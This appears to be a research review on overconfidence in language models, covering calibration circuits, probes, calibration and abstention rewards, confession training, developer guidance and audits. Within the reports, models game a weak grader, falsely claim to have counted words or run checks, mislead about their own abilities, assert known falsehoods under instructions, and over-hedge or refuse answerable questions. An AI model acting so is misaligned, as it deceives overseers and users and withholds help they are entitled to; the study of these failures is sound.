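Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for a circuit (a set of connected parts of a network that together produce some behaviour) that raises stated confidence in wrong answers. They took questions that two 3-billion-parameter models had answered wrongly, replaced the model's answer with the correct one, and measured how strongly the model then preferred high confidence numbers to low ones. They selected the cases in which this preference fell sharply, meaning that the model was more confident in its wrong answer than in the correct one.

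Researchers traced the models' preference for high numbers to a small part of each network. Removing 3,000 of the more than 500,000 connections eliminated 74% to 79% of that preference on two sets of trivia questions. To learn what this circuit responds to, they tried other replacements in Qwen2.5-3B. In one example, the model had said that Henry Feilden, a politician, was an architect.

| Replacement for the model's answer | Example | Average change in the preference for high numbers |
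|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | politician | −8.5 |
| Correct answer in other words | political leader | −8.2 |
| Wrong answer of the same kind | priest | −7.7 |
| Unrelated answer | board game | −8.7 |

The preference fell by about the same amount whether the replacement was true, false or absurd, so the circuit seems to raise the model's confidence in its own answer largely regardless of whether that answer is correct. Similarly, in the adviser experiment, Gemma became too confident when it could see its first answer.

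Zhao and colleagues left out cases in which the correct answer raised the model's confidence. When they analysed those cases separately, none of the ten most important components matched the original ten, so other parts of the network may respond to correct answers.

Steering the ten main components reduced calibration error on one set of trivia questions from 0.49 to 0.11 in Qwen and from 0.57 to 0.02 in Llama. But a standard rescaling of stated confidence gave lower error in all four comparisons. Zhao and colleagues give no AUROC for the steered models, so steering may have lowered confidence in right and wrong answers alike.

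### Why a familiar name can lead to an invention

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a "can't answer" circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that is on by default and makes the model decline questions. Signals for familiar people and things switch it off. When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, his name switches off the circuit and the model answers "basketball". When the user asks about Michael Batkin, an invented name, the circuit stays on and the model responds that it doesn't know. When the researchers artificially activated the signals for familiar names, the model made up an answer about Batkin.

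The circuit fails when a model recognises a name but doesn't know the fact in question. When asked to name a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper he did not write. Recognising his name had probably suppressed the refusal, so the model produced a plausible title instead.

Familiarity with a person is a poor guide to whether the model has learned a particular fact about them. The model can therefore invent such a fact without having hidden information that its answer is false. It may be confident because it relies on familiarity.

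### Whether models act on their confidence

A confidence signal can make a model humbler only if it affects what the model does, and in Gemma 3 27B it affects whether the model answers. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave the model multiple-choice questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain. Without steering, it abstained on 28% of them. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest towards high confidence lowered it to 7%.

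However, the signal was not very good at identifying errors. With the strongest low-confidence steering, the model answered 33.5% of the questions and got 59% of those right. With the strongest high-confidence steering, it answered 93% and got 54% right. If steering only changed which questions the model answered, it would have been right on about 51% of the extra ones, twice the 25% expected from guessing. When steered to be more cautious, the model would therefore mostly have withheld answers that were almost as reliable as the ones it still gave.

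Kumaran and colleagues conclude that confidence drives abstention, without any privileged access to whether the answer is correct. A probe on the activations just before the answer supports this interpretation, because it separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.59. In all four models they analysed, including GPT-4o, stated confidence helped to predict abstention even after they accounted for token probabilities, although it was worse than token probabilities at identifying right answers.

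### "Knows but does not say" or "does not know"

Miao and Ungar describe overconfidence as "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit". *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) offers some of the clearest evidence for this view. Gemma 3 4B answered 57% of a set of trivia questions correctly but stated near-maximum confidence in about 98% of its answers. Its stated confidence predicted which answers were correct barely better than chance (AUROC 0.554). Probes on its activations did better, with AUROCs between 0.619 and 0.837 depending on the layer and token, so the activations contained information about its errors that its stated confidence left out.

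Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) take the opposite view in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*. They argue that a model's stated confidence is just more generated text, since the model learns how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they do. They rely on other people's experiments for this point. All three are affiliated with the company Duo Dimensio and argue for a different class of model.

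The line-break experiments count against the strongest version of Vandeventer and colleagues' argument, that a model only imitates how people talk about confidence. If that were so, copying a signal from one question to another should not transfer the confidence as well, but it did. Vandeventer and colleagues also say that a language model has no natural way to abstain, but Claude 3.5 Haiku had a circuit for declining to answer that was on by default. The circuit that Zhao and colleagues found does fit a weaker version of the argument, because it raised confidence largely regardless of whether the answer was correct.

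An experiment on error detection suggests that each view is right about some mistakes. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma 3 27B its own trivia answers and asked whether each was correct. The model had answered 75.5% correctly. It endorsed 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. At these rates, out of 1,000 answers, it would reject about 78 wrong ones and 15 right ones, so a rejection was a reliable warning, but it would endorse about 167 wrong ones.

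A probe at the line break after an answer predicted whether the model would endorse that answer, with an AUROC of 0.986. This does not show that the model has near-perfect knowledge of its own errors, because the probe predicted the model's verdict rather than whether the answer was right. Even among wrong answers, the probe could separate those the model would reject from those it would accept. For the errors it rejected, doubt was already detectable before the model was asked to judge the answer. For the errors it endorsed, this signal looked much as it did for answers the model considered correct, so it provides no evidence of hidden doubt.

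The model's activations contained some information that its replies lacked. When the model changed a wrong answer, the new one was right about a third of the time. Its stated confidence couldn't predict which new answers would be right, but a probe of its activations did somewhat better than chance (AUROC 0.614). The same approach worked better in Qwen 2.5 7B (0.774).

### What a probe can establish

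Even a very accurate probe doesn't show whether a model knows that it is wrong. Researchers fit the probe using an answer key, which the model doesn't have, and a model's internal states can contain information about an error without the model knowing about the error. A probe might also succeed by recognising hard questions. Miao and Ungar's probe predicted how often a model would solve each problem, so it could have learned that the model tends to get long or unusual problems wrong. Knowing how hard a problem is helps, but it doesn't identify which answers to equally hard problems are wrong.

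A signal researchers can read may also have no effect on the model. Kumaran and colleagues could read both accuracy and stated confidence from positions where steering did nothing. Conversely, removing a signal the model uses may have no effect if the network also stores it elsewhere. In the error-detection experiment, removing the activations at the line break changed nothing, apparently because the last token of the answer carried similar information. In some layers, removing both did more damage than removing only the answer token's activations.

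Probes may not work on new tasks either. Kadavath and colleagues found that P(IK) was less well calibrated on tasks that differed from those used to train it. In the error-detection experiment, the signal for detecting errors carried over from trivia to judging whether one sentence follows from another, but the directions that predicted successful corrections did not. Miao and Ungar showed that a steering direction from mathematics could change stated confidence on other subjects, but they tested their full correction method only on mathematics.

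Most of these experiments used open models with between 3 and 27 billion parameters, because outsiders can't read the activations of models such as GPT or Claude. Anthropic could examine Claude 3.5 Haiku, but that model is from 2024. In larger models, reports might match internal signals more closely, or the activations might contain more information that the models don't report.

A more direct test of the dispute would use only the answers that a model endorses when asked to check them. Researchers could match right and wrong answers for difficulty, train a probe to separate them, and test it on a new subject. If the probe still worked, the model would contain information about its errors that it doesn't use even when checking. If the probe did no better than chance, that would suggest the model needs outside evidence, such as a search result or a failed test, to discover those errors.

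## Training and written guidance meant to make models humble

Rewarding small open models for reporting their confidence honestly makes them much less overconfident, and rewarding them for admitting that they don't know reduces their errors. Both methods require questions whose answers a grader can check. Training a model to react as if it were incapable also makes it say "I don't know" more often, but even on questions it can answer. Anthropic and OpenAI have also written guidance on how their models should handle uncertainty, and its effect is harder to measure.

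### A reward that is highest for honest confidence

Reasoning models usually learn from a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which encourages guessing. To also encourage models to report their confidence honestly, a developer needs a reward that a model can't increase by exaggerating or understating how sure it is. A penalty based on the Brier score has this property.

Suppose a model's answer has a probability p of being right, and the model states a confidence of q. The penalty is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong, so on average it is

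p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on the stated confidence, and (q − p)² is zero only when q equals p. The model therefore gets the smallest average penalty by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, the average penalty is 0.24 for stating 60%, 0.33 for stating 90% and 0.40 for stating 100%.

Squaring the gap between the stated confidence and the outcome is essential. Without squaring, a model that is right 60% of the time would receive an average penalty of 0.48 for stating 60% confidence but only 0.40 for stating 100%, so it would learn to exaggerate its confidence.

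Used alone, however, the Brier penalty would reward nonsense. A model could answer "banana" to every question, state 0% confidence and never lose anything. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore keep the usual point for a right answer and subtract the Brier penalty from it. The average reward is then

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

If the model states its true confidence, its average reward is p², where p is the chance that its answer is right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right gets 0.36 on average, while an answer sure to be wrong, such as "banana", gets 0. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true confidence in it.

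The logarithmic score, another standard scoring rule, could not replace the Brier penalty here. It also favours honest confidence, but its penalty for a confident error has no upper limit. If a right answer earned one point, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with honest confidence, would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, and "banana" would again be the better choice. A larger reward for right answers would only move the problem to answers that are less likely to be right.

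The Brier penalty hardly distinguishes near-certainty from certainty. A model that states 100% when its true chance of being right is 99.9% loses, on average, one millionth of a point more than if it had stated 99.9%. Peirce thought the distinction was important, but a model is unlikely to learn it from such a small penalty.

### What calibration rewards achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). They used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. The model reasoned, answered, wrote a short analysis of what might be wrong with its answer, and stated its confidence. The researchers compared this model with a copy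 rewarded only for right answers.

| | Right answers | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, before this training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA, ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six other tests, before this training | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Six other tests, ordinary reward | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six other tests, calibration reward | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

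On HotpotQA, the ordinary model's calibration error equalled its share of wrong answers, as it would if the model stated about 100% confidence every time. The calibration reward nearly eliminated this error with almost no loss of accuracy. On the six other tests, which covered trivia, mathematics, science and common sense, ordinary training worsened calibration, while the calibration reward improved it.

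Much of the improvement came from matching stated confidence to average accuracy. The ordinary model had a Brier score of 0.37 and the RLCR model 0.21, where lower is better. A model that was right 62% of the time and always stated 62% would score about 0.24, so only a small part of the gain came from telling right answers from wrong ones. Still, an AUROC of 0.69 is useful when the alternative is 0.50, which is no better than chance.

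Damani and colleagues also tested whether an instruction could replace the reward. Telling the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error rose only to 0.09 when it was told to skip that analysis. The reward therefore mattered far more than the instruction, which fits the mixed results of humility prompts.

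The method still left a calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tests, and the model sometimes assigned high confidence to several contradictory answers. The researchers also gave another copy a warm-up of 500 examples of good uncertainty analysis before training it on mathematics. This copy had the best calibration on unfamiliar subjects, but it answered 43.8% of those questions correctly, compared with 50.9% for a copy without the warm-up.

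### Why low confidence is hard to learn

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model already produces, which is a problem for models that almost never state low confidence. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested three recent open models on mathematics problems and found that fewer than 5% of the models' responses stated a confidence below 50%. The stated confidence was concentrated on a few high values, even when the answers were wrong.

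Wang and colleagues prove that training pushes a model towards a particular confidence value in proportion to how often the model already states it. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right about a question, and states 95% confidence in 999 of 1,000 attempts and 30% in the other. Stating 30% earns a better reward, but by their formula the push towards it is about 250 times weaker than if the model stated 30% half the time.

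They then trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR. Its calibration error fell, but its AUROC did not improve, because the model mostly shifted between a few high confidence scores. From one set of mathematics problems to a much harder one, its accuracy fell by 39.1% and its average confidence by only 9.7%.

This result conflicts with the rise in AUROC that Damani and colleagues reported. The results may differ because Damani's team started from a model that had only been pre-trained, while Wang and colleagues started from a finished reasoning model with more settled behavior. The missing paragraphs in HotpotQA may also have given Damani's model an obvious cue for when to lower its confidence.

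Wang and colleagues propose an extra training stage, CalibSFT, which teaches the model to use the whole range of confidence before reinforcement learning begins. The model answers each question 50 times. Each response gets a target confidence, the average of the model's success rate on that question and the response's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a problem in 20 of 50 attempts, the right responses get a target of 70% and the wrong ones 20%, so the average target is still the model's true success rate of 40%. The model then trains on equal numbers of examples for each target. It learns confidence from all of them but learns reasoning only from the right ones. Across 16 tests and five training methods, starting with this stage reduced calibration error and improved discrimination, with similar accuracy.

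### Whether the same reward could teach revision

In these experiments the model answers once and nobody objects, so they don't show whether a calibrated model would revise well. In principle, a developer could instead apply the RLCR reward to the answer the model gives after an objection. If the earlier model with 90% confidence faces disagreement from an adviser who is right 70% of the time, its answer still has a 79% chance of being right. Keeping that answer and reporting 79% confidence earns an average reward of 0.79² ≈ 0.63, while switching to the adviser's answer earns at most 0.21² ≈ 0.04 on average.

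If the adviser is right 95% of the time, the original answer has only a 32% chance of being correct. Switching then scores about 0.46 on average, while keeping the first answer at 90% confidence scores about −0.23. The same reward would therefore discourage both giving in too easily and being too stubborn, provided the training included reliable and unreliable objections. It would be much less effective at teaching small adjustments, because a model that kept its answer after the weaker adviser's objection but stayed at 90% instead of falling to 79% would lose only about 0.01 points.

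### Rewards for saying "I don't know"

Some developers train models to abstain rather than to state their confidence as a percentage. Mohamadi and colleagues found that frontier models almost never abstained when a prompt warned of large penalties for wrong answers, so they put the penalty into the training reward. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, uses the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests. With a penalty of 10 for a wrong answer, for example, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds about 91%.

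The researchers first trained Qwen3-1.7B on "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which some people always tell the truth, the others always lie, and the solver must work out who is who. With no penalty for wrong answers, the model answered every puzzle and was wrong about 15% of the time. With a penalty of 1, it was wrong less than 2% of the time, and it declined to answer about 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easy ones. With a penalty of 20, it declined to answer any of them.

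Partway through training, the model with a penalty of 10 declined 97% of the easy puzzles. It later went back to declining only 10% of them, while still declining over 95% of the hard ones. It had therefore learned to distinguish the puzzles worth attempting, rather than simply losing the ability to solve them.

A larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, showed a similar but less sharp pattern on difficult competition mathematics. Two figures are calculated here by subtraction: the share of right answers at a penalty of 10 and the share of questions declined at a penalty of 1.

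| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | About 0% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | About 6% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

The penalty of 1 removed nearly half the errors and lowered the share of right answers by only one percentage point. The penalty of 10 removed another 3.5 points of errors, but also about 25 more points of right answers. If the extra refusals replaced answers like those of the model with a penalty of 1, about 88% of those answers would have been right. This is just below the 91% accuracy at which answering becomes worthwhile under a penalty of 10, so the model was about as cautious as its reward required. The extra refusals might be worthwhile for someone calculating a drug dose, but they would deprive a student checking homework of many right answers.

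Mohamadi and colleagues found that RLCR did as well as their method when errors carried no penalty, but their method scored higher when errors were penalized, especially when the penalty was high. However, their method requires training a separate model for each penalty. When they trained a single model to follow the penalty stated in the prompt, it abstained only slightly more at higher penalties.

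When a model abstains, the question can also be passed to another model or a person. Mohamadi and colleagues passed each mathematics problem from the most cautious model to less cautious ones until one answered. This system got 90.0% of the problems right with an average of 1.58 attempts, close to the accuracy of a majority vote among 16 attempts. But the last model always answers, so most of the other 10% presumably received wrong answers. A user who wanted few errors would need to stop before the last model or send the remaining problems to a person.

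### When the reward for abstaining goes wrong

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the right size of the reward for saying "I don't know" depends on the model. The researchers used two small models and multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1, and "I don't know" earned a reward r, which the researchers varied. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, answering earns 2p − 1 points on average, which is more than r when p is above (1 + r)/2.

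| Reward for "I don't know" | Chance of being right needed to answer | Qwen-3-4B: right / wrong / declined | Granite-3.3-2B: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 61% / 39% / 0% | 49% / 51% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60% / 33% / 7% | 46% / 46% / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 56% / 27% / 16% | 15% / 6% / 78% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48% / 10% / 41% | 0% / 0% / 100% |

Before training and without the option to abstain, Qwen got 67.5% right and 32.5% wrong. At a reward of 0.3, its errors fell by 22 percentage points and its right answers by nearly 20. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of up to ten points could be due to chance, but the fall in errors is larger than that.

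When the reward for abstaining was 0.3 points, Granite refused to answer anything, which was close to the best policy available. If it had kept answering the fifth of the questions that it answered at a reward of 0, it would have averaged about 0.32 points instead of 0.30. Granite knew too little, or could tell too little about what it knew, to gain much by answering. Rewarding abstention can stop such a model from giving wrong answers, but it can't make the model useful.

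On open-ended mathematics, by contrast, the trained model never abstained. Granite originally said "I don't know" in only 0.03% of its replies, so reinforcement learning almost never had an abstention to reward. Wang and colleagues found the same difficulty with low confidence.

Jha and colleagues tried to teach a model to abstain by first training it on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the correct answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, the model declined 39% of the problems, got 35% right and got 26% wrong. The researchers count this as a success because the untrained model was wrong on about half. But when the abstaining model did answer, it was right only 57% of the time, whereas the model that never abstained got 66% right and 34% wrong. The random examples taught the model to say "I don't know" but did not teach it which problems to decline.

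### Confessions

A model may also recognise a fault in its answer without telling the user, like the agents that noticed conflicting sources but didn't mention them. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way of training a model to disclose such faults in a separate report. After the model has answered, a system message prompts it to list the instructions the answer should have followed, assess whether the answer followed each one, and mention any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

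A separate reward model scores this confession only for honesty and completeness. Its score never affects the reward for the answer, so admitting a fault does not lower that reward. In one example, a user asked for a letter with sentences of alternately 12 and 18 words. The model wrote a number after each sentence as if it had counted the words, but some of the numbers were wrong. In its confession, it admitted that it had not met the requirement.

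OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations it failed to confess therefore depends on how often it broke instructions. That share would be about one in 11 if it broke them in half the cases, and nearly half if it broke them in a tenth.

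The researchers also trained a model with a weak grader that it could fool. Its answers increasingly exploited the grader's mistakes, but its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all its violations. OpenAI thinks this happened because giving a true account with evidence is easier than inventing a false one that will survive checking. The graders therefore don't need advance information about whether the model broke a rule, but the method relies on honesty remaining easier than lying.

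Almost all the missed confessions occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. A confession can therefore reveal doubts the model left out of its answer, but not errors it believes are correct. An honest confession would presumably also have missed the many wrong answers that Gemma endorsed when asked to check them. OpenAI describes the work as a small proof of concept and says that confessions expose bad behaviour but don't prevent it.

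### Training a model to react as if it were incapable

Developers also train models to have a character, partly by giving them examples of how that character speaks. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether such examples change more than how a model speaks. They drew on the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory, which underlies cognitive behavioural therapy. According to the theory, a few core beliefs people have about themselves shape how they react to events, explain them and cope with them.

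The researchers had GPT-4o write 343 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, from the point of view of someone who believes they are incapable. It also wrote reactions to the same events for five other beliefs, including the belief that one is capable. The researchers then trained a separate version of each model on each set. The reactions rarely named the belief, and "I don't know" appeared in only four of the 343 "incapable" ones.

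They then gave three of the models 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, with "I don't know" added as an option. The "incapable" versions assigned this option a higher probability than the "capable" ones did. Without the option, the two versions were almost equally accurate, so their knowledge did not differ.

To check whether the extra doubt was justified, Wu and colleagues looked only at questions that both versions answered correctly when "I don't know" was not an option. The table compares the average probability of that answer on these questions, and also gives the difference between the two versions across all 817 questions.

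| | "Incapable" version | "Capable" version | Difference on these questions | Difference on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, first run | 9.8% | 3.1% | 6.7 points | 6.8 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, second run | 12.1% | 4.4% | 7.7 points | 7.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, third run | 12.9% | 3.7% | 9.2 points | 8.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.3% | 3.6% | 16.7 points | 15.8 points |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 14.7% | 3.6% | 11.1 points | 11.9 points |

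The training made the models more hesitant in general, rather than better at recognising their ignorance. If they had become better at recognising it, "I don't know" should have become more likely mainly on the questions they got wrong, but the difference between the versions was about as large on questions both got right as on the whole test. Some of the right answers were probably lucky guesses, which would justify some doubt, but that can't explain why the difference was no larger on the other questions.

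The experiment compares two trained versions with opposite beliefs, so part of the difference may come from the "capable" version abstaining less than the original model did. The other version was taught that it was incapable, which is a much stronger claim than that it was fallible. A person can believe "I could be wrong about this" and still be good at the subject. Training a model on reactions written from that belief might do less harm, but the study did not test this.

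The "incapable" Llama models were also more likely to change their answer to a mathematics problem after the researchers told them it was wrong. They did so 11 to 47 percentage points more often than the "capable" versions. There was practically no difference in Qwen or Gemma. A negative self-image can therefore make some models easier to sway.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* in January 2026. The document describes the character and values the company wants its Claude models to have. It is written mainly for Claude and is used in training. Anthropic asks Claude to have calibrated confidence and to take responsibility for its mistakes without perfectionism. The company also wants Claude to be useful, and rejects "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" help.

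Anthropic writes that training is far from perfect and that a version of Claude could have harmful values or mistaken views without knowing it. It therefore asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to oversee and correct AI systems, for example by resisting when an authorised person tells it to stop. This applies "even if Claude is confident in its reasoning", and even if someone has persuaded it that a harmful action is justified.

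Claude can be confident in an argument and still refuse to risk too much on it, just as Peirce's rich man should not bet his fortune even on twice two being four. If resisting correction would do 1,000 times as much harm when Claude is wrong as it would do good when Claude is right, Claude would need to be more than 99.9% sure it was right before resisting was worthwhile. Few arguments about ethics deserve that much confidence, particularly when Claude's own judgment may be flawed.

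Anthropic asks Claude not to sabotage an instruction to stop, whatever arguments it encounters, but Claude may still conclude that the instruction is mistaken and say so. Because the commitment limits only what Claude does, Claude can still change its beliefs, which is a reply to the objection that a commitment no argument can change is the opposite of fallibilism. The arrangement assumes that the people in charge are more likely to correct errors than to introduce them, though they are fallible too. Anthropic says that the constitution itself will probably look misguided in places and that the company expects to revise it.

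OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which the company calls its formal framework for model behaviour in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The blogger thezvi lists its rules by level of authority in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Expressing uncertainty, stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions when appropriate are guidelines. The rules against lying, sycophancy and factual errors are at the user level, which is harder to override. This ranking is sensible if a user asks for a one-word answer, because the model can leave out its doubts but should not state something it believes to be false, although leaving out a serious doubt can mislead a user as much as a false statement.

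### A trait of character or a measured skill

The two companies' guidance describes humility partly as a trait that a model should show across all its work, while the calibration and abstention rewards score it as a skill. Cochinescu explicitly distinguishes the two, calling the willingness to show doubt and admit mistakes a disposition and calibration a competence. A model can show more or less doubt without any change in what it knows.

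The best argument for training humility as a trait is that most questions have no answer key. A grader can't score whether a model was right to doubt its career advice, its reading of a poem or its own values, so RLCR-style rewards aren't available. Anthropic argues that good judgement adapts to new situations better than rules do. A model can also have a skill and not use it. Claude Code noticed conflicts but didn't report them, and GPT-5-mini kept answering despite its stated doubts. Those models needed to be more willing to report their doubts or act on them.

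The argument for teaching models to recognise what they don't know is that, without this skill, humility only changes how they talk. Cochinescu's experiment includes a version of his program that expresses as much doubt as possible about every answer. Its doubt is no more informative than a coin toss about which answers are wrong, yet someone who judged humility by tone would rate this version the humblest. The "incapable" models are a less extreme example, because they became more doubtful without becoming any better at recognising what they didn't know.

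Anthropic warns in Claude's constitution that training even a narrow behaviour can have broad effects on a model's understanding of itself. A model trained to always recommend professional help when a user discusses emotional topics might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the user. Training a model to hedge by rule could have the same effect. Wu and colleagues' results support this warning, though they tested much smaller models than Claude.

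On present evidence, developers have better reason to trust rewards for measured skill than character training wherever answers can be checked, because researchers have shown that these rewards make confidence more accurate. Elsewhere developers have to rely on character training, but they can still test its effects on questions with known answers. For example, researchers could train two copies of a model that differ only in whether the training includes the guidance on uncertainty, then compare how often each copy declines questions it can and can't answer, and how it responds to true and false objections.

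Wu and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind, using a sentence or short description in the prompt to tell four models that they were incapable or capable. In three of the four, this reproduced the difference in "I don't know" answers that training had produced. Written guidance about a model's nature can therefore change what it does as well as how it speaks, but this guidance was not about calibration and was in the prompt rather than in training.

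OpenAI has partly tested its own guidance, and announced early results on how well its models adhere to the Model Spec in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. Measuring adherence is a weaker test than comparing two copies, because a model may follow a rule for reasons unrelated to the document. For a rule such as "express uncertainty", the score also needs to depend on whether the uncertainty was warranted, or a model that hedges everything will get a perfect score.

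## Deployed systems and the people who rely on them

Developers report that some of their newest models make fewer false claims than earlier ones, but they measure this with tests they designed themselves. Outside auditors still find wrong answers in the chatbots people use, and the wording often gives no sign of which answers are wrong. In experiments, people benefited when a model expressed doubt mostly about its wrong answers, but they also tended to reject right answers when the model expressed doubt about them.

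### What developers measure

A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra, the flagship model the company began releasing in September 2026, with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, adds another comparison. In the same month, Anthropic compared Claude Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5. The two companies count different things as failures.

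| Test | What counts as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: conversations that users had flagged for errors | A factual error in the new reply | Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol |
| OpenAI: claims about the model's own abilities | A misleading claim about what the model can do | Sol 12.2%, Astra 4.2% |
| OpenAI: coding tasks | A false report about the work, such as a check that never took place | Sol's rate was four times Astra's |
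| OpenAI: tasks with no working search tool | A final message that doesn't mention the problem | Sol's rate was ten times Astra's |
| Anthropic: factual questions without web search | A wrong answer | Mythos 5.1 gave more wrong answers than Mythos 5, but also more right ones |

The figures in the second row probably measure how often a model makes misleading claims about its capabilities, such as having access to a tool it lacks, rather than how often it gets a date wrong or invents a reference. The Next Web (2026) reported that Astra's "hallucination rate" fell from 12.2% to 4.2%, and OpenAI's table of results calls the test an "internal hallucination benchmark". But the text of the announcement describes a test of misleading claims about the model's capabilities, on which Astra did three times better than Sol, and 12.2 is about three times 4.2.

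None of OpenAI's figures shows how often users encounter these faults, because the company chose conversations and coding tasks that were likely to produce them. It also ran the deception tests without the standard instructions that its products use to discourage such behaviour. A tenfold difference could mean a fall from 50% to 5% or from 1% to 0.1%.

Of these tests, the search test comes closest to measuring humility, because the model only has to admit that it couldn't look something up. Sol failed in a similar way when a user asked about the biography of Doctor Fry, which Sol could not read. If Astra's improvement carries over to ordinary use, Astra should be much more likely to admit that it couldn't read a source.

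Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and had a slightly lower net score. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an earlier Anthropic system card, the net score in such tests is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, so the additional wrong answers slightly outnumbered the additional right ones. For example, the newer model might have given ten more right answers and 11 more wrong ones. For someone who gives right and wrong answers equal weight, the change would be worth 10 − 11 = −1 point, which is hardly noticeable. For someone who considers an error three times as bad, it would be worth 10 − 33 = −23 points, and the older model would be clearly better.

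Anthropic also found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When its standing instructions required it to assert something it knew to be false, it more often complied if it judged the harm to be low. Better factual knowledge would not prevent such statements. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 improved markedly over Sonnet 4.6 on hallucination and sycophancy, except for "wet blanket" responses. The phrase suggests needlessly discouraging replies, which may be a side effect of training a model to agree less.

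### Outside audits

Independent checks are valuable because developers choose the tests, grade the answers and sell the models. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact had recorded errors such as the chatbot Grok saying that a fire in Glasgow was in Tel Aviv. In 2026, it argued that nobody was systematically evaluating these services in the public interest, and it built a benchmark to do so.

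For the first report in October 2026, Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its fact checkers and data scientists asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. They scored the answers on five criteria:

- factuality
- transparency, which includes communicating uncertainty and acknowledging limitations
- timeliness, which includes recognising when information may be out of date
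- consistency over time and between different wordings of a question
- civic responsibility, such as balance on questions that matter to democracy

The team marked by hand repeated answers to 22 questions, ranging from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central falsehoods the team was looking for on the more sensitive civic questions. But some models presented outdated information as current, and several gave a single rule for the whole United Kingdom where its four nations have different ones. In a handful of cases the answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

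Full Fact's title describes the problem as one of confidence. A chatbot can answer a question wrongly one day and correctly the next, but someone who asks once sees only one answer. If the chatbot words both answers equally firmly, the user has no reason to suspect that it could answer differently.

Asking again on another day would expose some of these errors. If a model gives the wrong answer at random on one day in five, its answers on two different days would disagree 32% of the time. But repetition would not expose an outdated figure that the model gives every day. A general caveat such as "I may be wrong" also wouldn't help much with differences between the four UK nations, because it doesn't tell a reader in Scotland that the rule applies only in England.

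Other audits found similar faults. The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, tested models on questions about government services and found that the quality of answers varied greatly in all of them. Giving the models example answers to follow made their replies shorter and less accurate. The consumer organisation Which? noted that most AI tools admit they will make mistakes, but it still found too many errors, such as a wrong allowance for Isas, a type of tax-free savings account.

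Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports the institute's observation that people follow incorrect advice from automated systems because they miss signs of errors or think the system's judgement is better than their own.

### How people judge a system's confidence

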